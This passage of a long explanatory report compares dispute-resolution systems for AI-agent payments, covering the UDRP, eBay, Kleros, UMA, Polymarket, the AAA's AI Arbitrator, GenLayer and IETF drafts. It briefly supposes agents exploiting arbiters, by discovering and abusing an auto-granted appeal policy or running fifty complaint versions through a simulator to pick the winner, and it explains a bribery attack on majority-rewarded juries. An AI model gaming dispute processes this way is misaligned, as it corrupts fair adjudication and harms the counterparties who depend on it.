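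The choice of provider is more troubling. Complainants alone make it, so they can pick the provider most likely to favour them, a practice lawyers call forum shopping. A provider whose panels often side with registrants can therefore expect to lose business. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* attributes about 44% of the year's published decisions to providers other than WIPO, so Rule's claim that forum shopping sent all the cases to whichever provider seemed most favourable to complainants is too strong for today's market. But all the providers compete for complainants' business, and the registrant cannot refuse one that seems biased.

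eBay found a cheap remedy when it borrowed the UDRP as a model for reviewing unfair feedback on car sales. It appointed three outside providers and gave them cases in turn, so none could attract work by favouring complainants. It also replaced precedent with four written guidelines, to save everyone from searching old decisions. An x402 escrow could rotate its arbiters in the same way instead of using the one that the seller names, and some blockchain systems already draw paid jurors at random.

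Defenders of the UDRP point out that losers may still go to court, where a judge can consider the matter afresh, and DomainGang notes that courts have overruled some transfers. But a registrant has only ten business days to file before losing the domain, and a lawsuit can cost far more than most domains are worth, so the right to sue mainly protects people with valuable domains and money for lawyers.

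By the five tests for court-like power, the UDRP resembles a court in many ways. Registrants must accept it to get a .com address, registrars enforce its decisions, and earlier rulings shape later ones. Panels also decide some questions of public interest, such as whether a critic may use a company's name in a web address. The UDRP is not fully a court because its subject is narrow, its remedies are few and a court can overrule it.

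ICANN gave its domain-name dispute system most of its power at the outset, making acceptance compulsory and enforcement automatic when there was no case law and there were hardly any cases. The body of rules grew afterwards, written by panelists whom no registrant had elected and, in most cases, none had chosen. An AI arbiter built into a payment protocol could follow the same path much faster, so the time to examine its powers is when someone makes it the default.

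### Are the platforms courts already?

Van Loo (2016), in *The Corporation as Courthouse*, argues that lawyers should focus on how companies handle consumer disputes rather than on the arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. Few consumer disputes reach an arbitrator, while businesses' own departments, such as Apple's customer service, handle hundreds of millions a year. Van Loo includes other companies in the same system, such as American Express when it adjudicates between a buyer and a seller, and ratings websites that punish a business by damaging its reputation. If these companies' procedures are unfair, reforming arbitration will help very few people.

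Online dispute resolution platforms are usually said to handle claims that no court would have heard. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* repeats the popular comparison that eBay resolved more disputes than the entire US civil court system, but these were mostly small quarrels over purchases, and hardly any would have become lawsuits. Without eBay's process, a buyer with a broken $100 phone would usually have done nothing.

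That answer is convincing for the buyer but less so for the seller. A trader who makes a living on one marketplace can lose it through a series of small decisions, each involving too little money to be worth contesting, and a resulting suspension is serious enough for a court. The answer also doesn't account for how the platform uses its disputes, for example to rewrite the terms on which everyone trades. Van Loo would give the main public role to government agencies, which would supervise negotiations between consumers and companies. This suits the problem better than lawsuits do, because no one will sue over a bias worth $3 a case, but an agency that examined a million cases could find it.

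### What carries over to agents

Control of the money is the feature of online dispute resolution that applies best to disputes between agents. It made eBay's process and the chargeback effective, and the European platform failed without it. An escrow gives that control to whoever decides a dispute between agents. Preventing disputes should also work among agents. If thousands of buyers complain about duplicate records, the cheapest remedy is a standard term on duplicates, which agents could adopt overnight.

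eBay's knowledge of each sale does not carry over. It held the listing, the messages and both users' histories, and could tell an anxious buyer how long a parcel from that seller usually took. Agents' deals scatter this information among several companies. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) observes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed records of the kind AP2 produces could close part of this gap, if the arbiter gets to see them.

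The older systems also relied on the effort of filing to keep the number of disputes down. Many people will not fill in a form over a $5 magazine. An agent can dispute every 30-cent purchase almost effortlessly, and the seller's agent can contest every claim. A fee or deposit would probably have to replace the effort of filing. eBay charged $130 for each feedback review, partly to stop bad sellers from filing repeatedly to clean up their records. But a charge large enough to deter abuse could easily exceed the value of a very small honest claim.

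An arbiter could not keep much secret from agents. People probed every new eBay process for weaknesses, and some sellers reported false cancellations to recover their fees until eBay asked buyers to confirm them. eBay's policy of automatically granting first appeals against strikes worked because bidders didn't know about it. If thousands of buyers used the same agent software, the software could discover such a policy within days and appeal every strike.

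Language models change the last stage most. eBay's software could establish that a payment was missing, but an employee would have handled an argument about what "clean" means. A language model can read the agreement, weigh both companies' arguments and write a decision, so a platform no longer needs a person at that stage. In eBay's system, that was often the only stage at which anyone outside the dispute looked at the case.

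## How do smart contracts settle disputes through oracles and paid juries?

A blockchain escrow holds the disputed money but cannot inspect the goods, so it depends on an oracle to establish whether the retailer's file was clean. The contract cannot check the oracle's answer, so whoever supplies that answer decides who gets the money. Programmers call this the oracle problem.

Some facts, such as the price of bitcoin, are easy to supply because several data companies can report them and a program can average their figures. No such feed reports whether a file is "clean". The escrow could rely on one trusted company, but that would bring back the middleman that blockchain developers wanted to remove. Two projects, Kleros and UMA, pay strangers to answer instead. Kleros draws a jury for each dispute, while UMA lets anyone post an answer and holds a vote only if somebody challenges it. Both reward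 voters for agreeing with the majority.

### How Kleros draws and pays a jury

Suppose the retailer and the data company named Kleros in their agreement. The retailer files a complaint and pays the jurors' fees, and both companies upload evidence. The jurors are volunteers who have deposited, or staked, a token called PNK in one of Kleros's specialised courts, such as those for translation or technical questions. Software picks three of them at random. According to Kleros's white paper, staking more tokens improves a juror's chance of being picked.

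Nobody checks the jurors' names or qualifications. Kleros expects jurors who lack the skills for a court to lose money there and leave. Each juror reads the evidence, votes and writes a short justification, which the parties can read after the vote. If two of the three side with the retailer, the escrow refunds the $40. Those two jurors then share the fees and part of the third juror's deposit.

The data company can appeal to a jury of seven, then to one of fifteen, and so on. After enough appeals, the case moves to a broader court with more jurors to draw from. Kleros pays every juror according to the result of the last vote, so jurors who won in the first round can still lose if a later jury disagrees. Nethermind's copy of the project's paper, *Kleros 2.0*, describes a "lone voice of reason" effect, in which a single juror whose view prevails on appeal collects all of the first round's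 fees and lost deposits.

George's *Parameterization for Kleros courts* explains how Kleros sets jurors' fees and deposits. A juror who reads the case should make money on average, and one who votes without reading should lose it. In one court, about 90% of jurors' votes matched the final result. But about 70% of its cases ended in "reject", so a juror could have matched the result that often by always voting "reject".

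These two percentages set a minimum price for a jury. Suppose reading a case takes $5 worth of a juror's time, and ignore what jurors win from each other's deposits. The lazy juror earns the fee 70% of the time and pays the penalty for a wrong vote 30% of the time, so the penalty must be at least 7/3 of the fee to keep that juror from profiting. The honest juror also pays the penalty 10% of the time, so the fee must be at least $7.50 to cover the $5 of work. At that fee, three jurors would cost $22.50, more than half the price of the retailer's records.

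Kleros remains small. It reports resolving more than 2,000 disputes since its launch, some involving millions of dollars, whereas eBay had more than 2,000 disputes every hour.

### How UMA avoids most votes

UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. The escrow would post a question, such as whether the retailer's file met the agreement, along with instructions for answering it, a small reward and a deadline for challenges. Anyone, including the data company, could then propose an answer by putting up a bond. If nobody objected before the deadline, the answer would stand and the proposer would get the bond back with the reward.

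If the retailer's agent objects, it must also post a bond, and people who have staked the UMA token vote on the question. According to UMA, they have 24 hours to vote in secret and another 24 to reveal their votes. An answer needs the support of 65% of the staked tokens to win. UMA's *FAQs* state that a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, and anyone who votes with the minority or misses the vote loses 0.1% of their stake to the majority.

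Kleros limits each case to a few jurors and makes it hard for someone with an interest in the case to get onto the jury, whereas every UMA staker can vote on every dispute, including one they have bet on. Each UMA staker's votes are proportional to their tokens.

UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes any wrong answers that nobody noticed. Proposers do have a good reason to be careful, though. Polymarket, UMA's best-known user, is a site where people bet on future events. The bond there is typically $750, and Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward for an unchallenged answer at $2. At those rates, a proposer who loses the bond on more than about one answer in 375 will lose money overall.

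### What the $40 dispute would cost

Kleros's fees vary by court. Its Oracle Court handles disputes about real-world events, and the proposal that created it, published by Goverland, set a fee of 0.02 ether per juror, or 0.06 ether for a jury of three. Ether's price varies widely, but the jury costs more than the retailer's records whenever ether is above $667. At $2,000 per ether, the price assumed here for all Kleros figures, the jury costs $120.

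*KIP-89*, a May 2026 proposal from Kleros users, warns that arbitration can cost too much for small transactions and suggests a court for payments and escrow that would pay each juror 0.0015 ether. A jury would then cost about $9. To keep jurors attentive despite the low pay, the proposal would require each to stake at least 100,000 PNK.

In both systems the winner recovers what it put up. According to slides about Kleros published by WIPO, the losing party pays the jurors. The retailer's decision to complain therefore depends on its chance of winning. The table shows the chance at which complaining breaks even, ignoring appeals and blockchain fees. For UMA, it assumes Polymarket's usual bond and a vote after the first challenge.

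| | Kleros Oracle Court | Proposed payments court | UMA with a $750 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the retailer risks | $120 | $9 | $750 |
| Chance of winning needed if $40 is at stake | 75% | 18% | 64% |
| Chance of winning needed if $4.80 is at stake | 96% | 65% | 66% |

A retailer seeking only the proportional refund of $4.80 would have to be almost certain of winning in the Oracle Court. The UMA figure barely changes between the two claims because a successful challenger also collects $375 from the other side's bond. With much more money at stake in the bond than in the records, the retailer would mostly be betting on how the token holders will vote. An application can choose a smaller bond, but that also makes false answers and frivolous challenges cheaper.

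An appeal adds to the cost. George reports that the side that lost the previous round usually has to raise two to three times the next jury's fees. For seven jurors, that is $560 to $840 in the Oracle Court and $42 to $63 even in the proposed cheaper one. If only one side raises its share, that side usually wins by default. Kleros lets outsiders contribute to an appeal and rewards them if their side wins, which gives a poor party some protection against a rich one.

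Neither system is practical for a 30-cent purchase unless the buyer can combine many complaints into one case. Delay is also a problem, since an x402 payment settles in about a second, while the proposed payments court would take six days and a disputed UMA answer takes two to four. Kleros has made the mechanical parts cheap. In May, Kleros (2026) announced that agents could upload evidence through x402 for one cent. Most of the remaining cost is for human attention, which is why some newer networks use AI models as jurors.

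### Does the majority find the truth?

Kleros and UMA both rely on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand, each will try to guess where the other will go, and many will choose a famous place at noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. Both projects assume that the focal point in a dispute is the truth. A juror who can't talk to the others expects them to read the evidence, so reading it too is the safest way to match their votes.

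*Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller, 2026) argues that this often fails, because the parties would probably have settled if the right answer were obvious. Where there is a focal point, it may be a shared prejudice or a common mistake, and the system rewards jurors for following it. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller call these "phony focal points". They also object that even jurors who reach the right result do so by predicting one another's votes, whereas an arbitrator is supposed to work out which side has the better case.

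The retailer's complaint shows how this could happen. Suppose all three jurors privately think duplicates make a file unclean, but each suspects the other two will just count 10,000 rows and side with the seller. All three then vote for the seller, and Kleros's records show perfect agreement. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* similarly argues that the focal point may simply be the easiest answer. The Kleros project replies that its jurors are not picking arbitrary numbers, because the evidence and rules make some answers look fairer than others.

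Kleros's own data give the critics some support. Its figure of about 90% measures agreement with the final result, and the project has no independent record of the right answers. In the court where 92% of first-round votes matched the final result, only 78% of second-round votes did, which suggests that jurors agree less on hard cases. *KIP-87* reports that jurors in Kleros's busiest court of 2025, where votes were visible as they came in, sometimes reacted to the votes already cast. Kleros's token holders approved a new court with secret voting, but a transaction error kept the court from being created, and in May 2026 the team was drafting a new proposal.

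Hochgürtel's distinction between jurors who try to predict the others' votes and jurors who try to be right matters less in a simple case than in theory. If a seller delivered an empty file, both kinds of juror will open it and vote for the buyer. They diverge over words like "clean", which cause the disputes a plain program can't settle. Better drafting would help here too. George advises those who set up a court to foresee ambiguous situations and tell jurors how to handle them, which gives all jurors the same text to converge on.

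### A bribe that may cost nothing

Paying voters to match the majority also makes an unusual bribe possible. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the voter's normal reward, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose a juror earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The file is not clean, but the data company wants the jury to find that it is. Call that false answer X. The company promises 11 to anyone who votes for X if X loses, and locks the money in a smart contract so that jurors can rely on the promise. If X wins, it pays nothing. Each juror now faces these payments:

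| | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for X |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for the truth | 10 | 0 |
| Juror votes for X | 11 | 10 |

Voting for X pays more in both columns. A juror who is sure the bribe will fail should still vote for X and collect 11 instead of 10. If all the jurors reason this way, X wins, they collect their ordinary fees, and the company takes its money back, so the bribe costs it nothing.

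Deposits make the attack harder. If a juror in the minority also loses a deposit of 20, the briber has to promise more than 30 to cover the deposit and the missed fee of 10. The briber may still never have to pay the bribe, but must have the money and be willing to lock it up. Buterin also considered having voters coordinate against the briber, but found that each voter would gain by breaking the arrangement. He allowed that such voting systems might still work in practice, since enough people may vote honestly to make the briber doubt the attack would succeed.

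Kleros defends against bribery mainly through appeals. Bribing three jurors achieves little if a jury of seven will reverse their decision, because the three would then lose their deposits. The briber has to show that it can keep bribing through every later round. George calculates that, under the settings he describes, this would mean locking up around 110 million PNK, about 14% of the total supply Kleros reports. But a briber could pay for the appeals itself and save the bribe for the last possible round, after which no jury can reverse the result. George puts the cost of that at a multiple of the case's total fees. Kleros plans to remove this weakness in its second version by ending long disputes with a vote of all token holders, who could split the system in two if they rejected the outcome. That version was still in testing in May 2026.

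The appeal defence also works only if someone will pay for an appeal. Somebody will in a dispute over millions of dollars, but a retailer that lost $40 to bribed jurors would have to advance more than $40 to overturn the ruling, even in the proposed payments court.

UMA acknowledges that its 0.1% penalty is far too small to deter a large bribe. It relies instead on the value of its token. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw, and if they approved an obviously false answer, the token's price would probably collapse before they could sell. This should work when a vote is plainly corrupt, but it offers less protection when the question is ambiguous, because a dishonest answer may look like a reasonable reading.

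### Polymarket's disputed questions

Polymarket has tested UMA with much more money than any agent's purchase involves. Its traders buy shares that each pay $1 if an outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a UMA vote can make a large holding worthless.

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "Yes" after more than $7 million in trading, although no deal had been signed. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a security researcher who accused one large token holder of casting 5 million votes, a quarter of the total, through three accounts. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went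 against users' expectations but gave no refunds.

A quarter of the votes could not have met UMA's present 65% threshold alone. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* reproduces another explanation, from a Polymarket user called Tenadome. Tenadome said that the voters were the same large holders who decide every dispute, that most had ties to UMA's team, and that they ignored Polymarket's clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. If so, nobody needed to bribe them, and they voted as they expected each other to vote, which is the behaviour Hochgürtel criticises. On either account, a few large holders had most of the influence.

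A bigger dispute followed that summer over the word "suit", which, like "clean", had seemed clear enough until money depended on it. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that several news outlets called a suit, but UMA's voters settled the market as "No", after more than $200 million in trading.

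Polymarket and UMA have since changed some of the rules. In August 2025 UMA's voters approved a list of trusted proposers for Polymarket's markets, although according to Polymarket's current documentation anyone can propose an answer. The documentation describes a two-hour challenge period. The first challenge leads to a second proposal, and the question goes to UMA's voters only if someone challenges that too. Cases that reach a vote take four to six days in total. Polymarket can publish clarifications on the blockchain, which voters "should" consider but don't have to follow. For bets on whether a price will rise or fall, Polymarket uses average prices from another oracle, Chainlink, so there is nothing to vote on.

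Even with these changes, the same token holders still decide the hard questions. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute in June over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* (Miller, 2026) reports that almost 20% of the people judging disputes had a financial interest in the outcomes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. Polymarket's rival Kalshi settles such questions itself (DeFi Rate, *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*), so its traders know who is responsible for the decision.

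An arbitrator who had bet on one side of a case would normally have to step down. UMA has no such rule, and one would be hard to enforce because its voters are anonymous. Drawing jurors at random, as Kleros does, would reduce the problem, but someone who held most of the tokens would still dominate the juries.

### A Kleros ruling that became an award

Kleros and UMA can move money that is already in a smart contract. The winner needs a court to reach the loser's bank account or house, and Kleros acknowledges that international agreements do not recognise its process as arbitration. A landlord in Mexico avoided this problem by combining Kleros with a human arbitrator.

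A landlord and tenant had signed an arbitration agreement that allowed the arbitrator to send their dispute to Kleros. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* (2022), the arbitrator referred the case on 3 November 2020, and Kleros returned the decision of three jurors on 23 November. Four days later, the arbitrator issued an award in Guadalajara that incorporated the jurors' decision. A Mexican court later enforced the award.

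*How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, Virues's account on Kleros's own blog, describes a case in which three anonymous jurors decided who should win and a human arbitrator signed an award that made their decision enforceable. The arrangement worked because this kind of award was familiar to the court. Virues recommends introducing such technology into the justice system "discreetly", as a gentle way to win acceptance for it.

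## How do today's AI arbiters work?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now uses an AI system to draft awards, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. This is similar to the arrangement in Guadalajara, with AI in place of the jurors. GenLayer, the blockchain project, has no human arbitrator, so AI models decide the case and a program moves the money. Courts have established ways to enforce an award signed by an arbitrator, but a decision made only by AI models has to be enforced through control of an escrow.

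### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a nonprofit that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926. On 3 November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, opened the AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had previously used an AI tool to generate awards.

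Suppose the retailer and the data company both agreed to use it. The service's own page, AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, describes a procedure with these steps:

1. Each company submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the company corrects any mistakes in the summary.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues. Both companies comment on it, and their comments go to the arbitrator.
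3. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who edits the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator responds to the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and sends it to the companies.

The companies never see the AI's analysis or its draft. The retailer could correct the AI if it wrote that the retailer had accepted the duplicates, but only the arbitrator could catch bad reasoning, such as an argument that "clean" describes only the format of each record. Human arbitrators don't usually show the parties a draft either, but they have normally done the reasoning themselves. Here the arbitrator starts with an AI's list of issues, analysis and proposed result, and a busy arbitrator might change very little.

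The AAA has tried to prevent this by making arbitrators respond to the key issues before they reach the award. AAA-ICDR's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026 list a fix for a bug that had let arbitrators skip ahead to the sums of money. Other bugs remained. The case page could wrongly show that the claimant had never submitted its arguments, and the case summary or issue analysis could fail to appear. The AAA asks anyone who notices these bugs to get in touch so that it can check that the arbitrator has everything, but an arbitrator who trusted the screen might not realise that anything was missing.

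The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). It built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. Most arbitration awards are private, so few other organisations could have assembled such a collection. A model trained on unpublished awards can apply their reasoning to later cases, but the parties to those cases cannot read the awards or dispute that reasoning.

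### Has it decided anything?

The AAA advertises cases that finish 20–25% sooner and cost 35–45% less, and describes these savings as early results. However, *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the same percentages but reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, so the percentages probably began as projections or test results. The AAA claims a larger time saving in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, where it says cases take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40–50%.

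Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to consent to the AI Arbitrator, either in their contract or after the dispute has started. Contracts written before 2025 don't mention it, and once a dispute has started, a company that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

There appears to be no public report of a first award since March, though the service now accepts commercial disputes as well as construction ones. The AAA planned to take higher-value claims during 2026. As of July, it handled only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California. Parties elsewhere can choose a binding or a non-binding award. The filing form used to select a binding award by default, but the AAA considered this a fault and corrected it in July. Bridget McCormack, the chief executive who launched the system, has taken a job running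 the judiciary business of the legal AI company Clio, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

The AAA has added a Resolution Simulator, which predicts a non-binding outcome from one party's submission. The AAA hopes it will make cautious users more comfortable with the real procedure. It could also help them prepare. For example, an agent could run fifty versions of a complaint through such a simulator and file the one that did best.

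Disputes between agents suit the AI Arbitrator in some ways, because they usually have two parties, the evidence is already digital, and the retailer only wants money. But the service is still built around a human who reads the case, and even with a 45% discount, it costs more than half as much as an ordinary arbitration. The retailer would wait at least a month for a decision in a $40 dispute. If it won and the data company refused to pay, the retailer would have to go to court, because the AAA has no control over the money.

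### How GenLayer gets AI models to agree

An ordinary smart contract can't query a language model, because every computer on the network has to run the same program and get exactly the same output, and two models rarely answer a question in the same words. GenLayer's contracts are Python programs that can read live web pages and query language models. GenLayer makes this possible with what it calls the Equivalence Principle, which allows two answers that differ in form to count as the same.

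A validator is a computer on the network that checks results and votes on them. For each question, one validator acts as the leader and proposes an answer. The others, which may use different language models, judge whether the leader's answer is equivalent to their own.

GenLayer's introduction for developers includes an example in which a model plays a wizard guarding a gold coin. An adventurer asks for the coin, and the leader's model answers true or false. Each of the other validators puts the same request to its own model and compares the results. Only the true or false has to match, so two models that would hand over the coin agree even if one cites the adventurer's courage and the other the adventurer's poverty.

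Whoever writes the contract also writes the comparison, and small choices in it can change the outcome. Suppose a contract asks who should win a dispute and how much the buyer should get back. If the validators compare only the winner, the leader's model alone sets the amount. A looser test could ask the validators whether the leader's answer is acceptable, without having them work out their own first. Because "clean" has two reasonable readings, they might accept either one, and the result would depend on which validator was the leader.

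The losing party can appeal, which brings in more validators, up to 1,500. A larger panel of models is not necessarily more accurate.

GenLayer's validators do the work of an oracle themselves, so the contract's author doesn't have to hire an outside service to supply the facts. GenLayer advertises its contracts as needing "no oracles, no intermediaries", but the validators are still exposed to an oracle's problems. If the evidence is a live web page, for instance, the seller could edit it between the first ruling and the appeal.

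### Internet Court and the $40 dispute

In July 2026, GenLayer launched a standard called Internet Court for taking disputes to these panels. The standard can give agents a common way to ask for a ruling, but the ruling can be enforced only if an escrow has named the panel as its decision-maker, which x402, AP2 and A2A don't require. GenLayer already publishes tools for writing contracts that decide disputes, including Python and TypeScript libraries. GenLayer's ambition to become the place where agents take their disputes depends on buyers and sellers adopting the standard.

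The retailer's complaint could go through such a contract. When the agents make their deal, the data company's server proposes an escrow that pays out according to GenLayer's verdict, and the retailer's agent accepts by signing. After finding the duplicates, the retailer's agent submits the agreement, the file and a short argument, and the data company's agent replies. Because these contracts can combine fixed rules with prompts to models, the contract can count the 1,200 duplicates with ordinary code, then prompt the models to decide whether they break the promise of clean records and, if so, how much the retailer should get back.

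Suppose the leader's model finds a breach and proposes a refund of $4.80. If enough of the other validators reach an equivalent answer, the escrow returns $4.80 to the retailer and pays the data company the remaining $35.20, without needing either company's cooperation.

GenLayer runs its own blockchain, while the $40 in escrow probably sits on another, such as Base. Software has to carry the verdict from one to the other. Whoever controls that software could delay or change the verdict, so the retailer would have to trust its operator as well as the validators.

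Every validator must run its own model, so the cost rises with panel size. At one cent per run, a panel of five would cost five cents, which is affordable for a $40 purchase and might be tolerable for a 30-cent one. A panel of 1,500 would cost $15, more than three times the refund in dispute. The retailer would never pay that, but the data company might if it had sold the same file to thousands of buyers and expected the ruling to affect all of them, so appeals of this kind favour companies that appear in many disputes.

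Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, has proposed a system that falls between the AAA's and GenLayer's. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* covers an October 2026 interview with Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, about a plan for the company's blockchain, Arc. If someone disputed an agent's work, AI jurors or arbitrators would assess it alongside human arbitrators before a decision on whether to release the payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, which presumably means participants would put up deposits. He did not describe the service as available.

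Circle's plan is still vague, but its position in the market makes the plan important. In May it launched products for agents, including wallets with spending limits and a marketplace for paid services. If it added dispute resolution, one company would supply the currency, the network, the marketplace and the forum for disputes. A similar combination of roles gave eBay power over its sellers like that of a regulator.

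### Two drafts of a common procedure

An agent that trades with hundreds of sellers might have to deal with many different arbiters, each with its own forms. Two proposals would give these arbiters a common procedure. Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) defines standard messages for filing and deciding disputes. Stone's *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* also sets fees, deadlines and rules for appeals.

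Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, posts on its website. Anyone may submit one, and posting does not imply IETF approval. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Kotecha's lapsed in April 2026, and Stone's current version lasts until March 2027. Stone's April 2026 version had the official-sounding label "Standards Track", but the September version is labelled "Informational". Kotecha and Stone both have businesses in the field. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs a dispute service based on the Agentic Dispute Protocol, and Stone's, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the arbitrators.

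Nobody seems to have edited Kotecha's draft closely. It refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", which doesn't exist. Someone probably replaced "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout the text, including in the name of the Federal Arbitration Act.

Under Kotecha's protocol, the buyer's agent files a claim with a dispute service, which notifies the seller's agent. The seller's agent can admit or deny each part of the claim, raise defences and make its own claim. Both sides then send evidence, and the service passes the case to a panel, which issues an award. If the seller never replies, the service may be able to decide against the seller by default.

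Kotecha lets agents do all of this themselves, while Stone lets only the principal or an authorised delegate file a dispute. Stone's rule prevents an agent from starting thousands of disputes without its principal's approval, but it also means someone at the retailer has to look at a $40 complaint.

**Evidence.** Both drafts protect the record in much the same way. Software computes a hash of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item. Each new entry in the case file includes the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or rewrite an earlier one without detection. The hash can prove that the data company's log hasn't changed since it was submitted on Tuesday, but not that the log was accurate then.

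Stone's draft gives this limit more weight. It separates disputes that code can settle, such as a broken signature or a purchase outside the agent's signed limits, from disputes about whether the work was good enough. Code, not arbitrators, must decide the first kind. To let code settle more disputes, the draft would require every purchase to include acceptance tests that a program can run. The retailer's purchase, for example, would include a test for repeated product codes.

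Perhaps few buyers will write such tests. Stone credits much of the design to a brainstorming session among what appear to be AI agents, and reports that two dissented. One put the chance that a typical purchase would contain good enough tests at 35–45%, the other at 25%. Stone warns in the draft that the scheme will become uneconomic for purchases below $10 unless software helps people write the tests.

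Kotecha lets the parties and the dispute service choose who decides. A panel can contain AI systems, humans or both, and the sample award in the draft comes from two AI judges and one human. The parties also choose the legal method, so the same messages can lead to an arbitration award, an expert determination or a mediated settlement, which have very different legal effects.

Stone assigns disputes over purchases of up to $1,000 to a panel of AI arbitrators, which has four hours to decide. Disputes over larger purchases go to a panel of humans, which has 24 hours. Software picks the panel at random from a list, so neither party can choose a favourable arbitrator. This improves on the domain-name system, but a single company, SwarmSync, decides who is on the list.

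**Appeals.** Kotecha's protocol preserves the record for any appeal but provides no procedure for one. Under Stone's protocol, either party can appeal once, to five new arbitrators, four of whom have to agree. An appeal from an AI panel doesn't have to go to humans. Whether humans arbitrate depends on the purchase price, so the loser of a $900 dispute might never get a human decision.

### What Stone's protocol would charge

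The retailer would have 72 hours after delivery to file its complaint. Stone's IETF draft sets the fee at 10% of the purchase price, with a minimum of $1 for disputes that go to an AI panel, so the retailer would pay $4. It would get the fee back if it won, forfeit half if it lost but had brought new evidence, and forfeit all of it if the panel found the complaint frivolous. An appeal would cost $6.

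These charges are far below the $120 for a jury in Kleros's Oracle Court, but the fee depends on the price of the whole purchase, not the amount in dispute. The retailer would therefore risk $4 to recover $4.80. It could also lose part of the fee by asking for too much. In an example in the draft, a buyer who seeks a full refund and gets 70% of it forfeits half the fee. If the retailer asked for $40 and received $4.80, it might likewise lose $2.

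The minimum fee would be more than three times the price of a 30-cent purchase. The draft's lowest tier has no dispute procedure, which avoids this problem.

Another limit could affect honest buyers even more. To stop anyone from harassing sellers with complaints, the draft suggests letting a principal dispute no more than 0.5% of its purchases over 30 days. At eBay, about 1% of purchases went wrong. A buyer with that rate of problems could dispute only about half of them.

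The 70% refund example also shows how a questionable ruling could spread. A small business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, meaning Portland, Oregon, but the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The AI panel finds that the instruction was ambiguous and the agent's choice was reasonable, but it still refunds the business $175 and leaves the hotel with $75.

The hotel supplied the room the agent had ordered, and nothing in the example suggests it knew about the mistake. Contract law would often hold a buyer to an order its agent placed, so a court might well have awarded the hotel the full $250. Under the protocol, later arbitrators of similar cases would have to look up this ruling and either follow it or explain why their case is different. One debatable decision about Portland could affect what every hotel has to ask before accepting an agent's booking.

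Stone's protocol also lets anyone check a ruling by running a program, but the program confirms only that an authorised arbitrator signed the ruling, that nobody changed the case file, and that the two sides' shares add up to the whole. The Portland ruling would pass this check. Rulings under Stone's protocol have space for only one arbitrator's signature, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the panel was unanimous. Kotecha's protocol requires a signature from every panel member.

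The draft requires a 90-day trial before the system goes into full use. Its unanswered questions include whether 60% of disputes will settle automatically and whether anyone will challenge the arrangement in court.

### Can verification replace judgment?

In *RAILS* (2026), de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that the protocols for agents' payments and permissions depend on someone determining whether an agent did what it promised, but don't determine this themselves. They call the missing service clearing, after the stage in finance between a trade and its final payment when someone confirms what each side owes. They argue that an AI judge can contribute to clearing, but that its opinion alone should not be enough to move money.

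RAILS specifies such a service. The buyer and seller first sign a description of the job, including the tests it has to pass and the minimum quality of evidence that will count. As the agent works, the system collects evidence and grades each item by its source. Several independent checkers examine the evidence, and each must declare which items it relied on. The system gives more weight to checkers that relied on better evidence, combines their findings and instructs the escrow. The instruction remains provisional until the appeal period ends.

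The central rule is that no significant payment may be based on evidence weaker than the agreed minimum. In the retailer's case, the agreement might require a duplicate count from an independent program. The data company's assurance that the file was clean would then not be enough to release the $40, even if an AI judge found it persuasive. None of the other systems has a rule like this, and GenLayer or the AAA could usefully adopt it.

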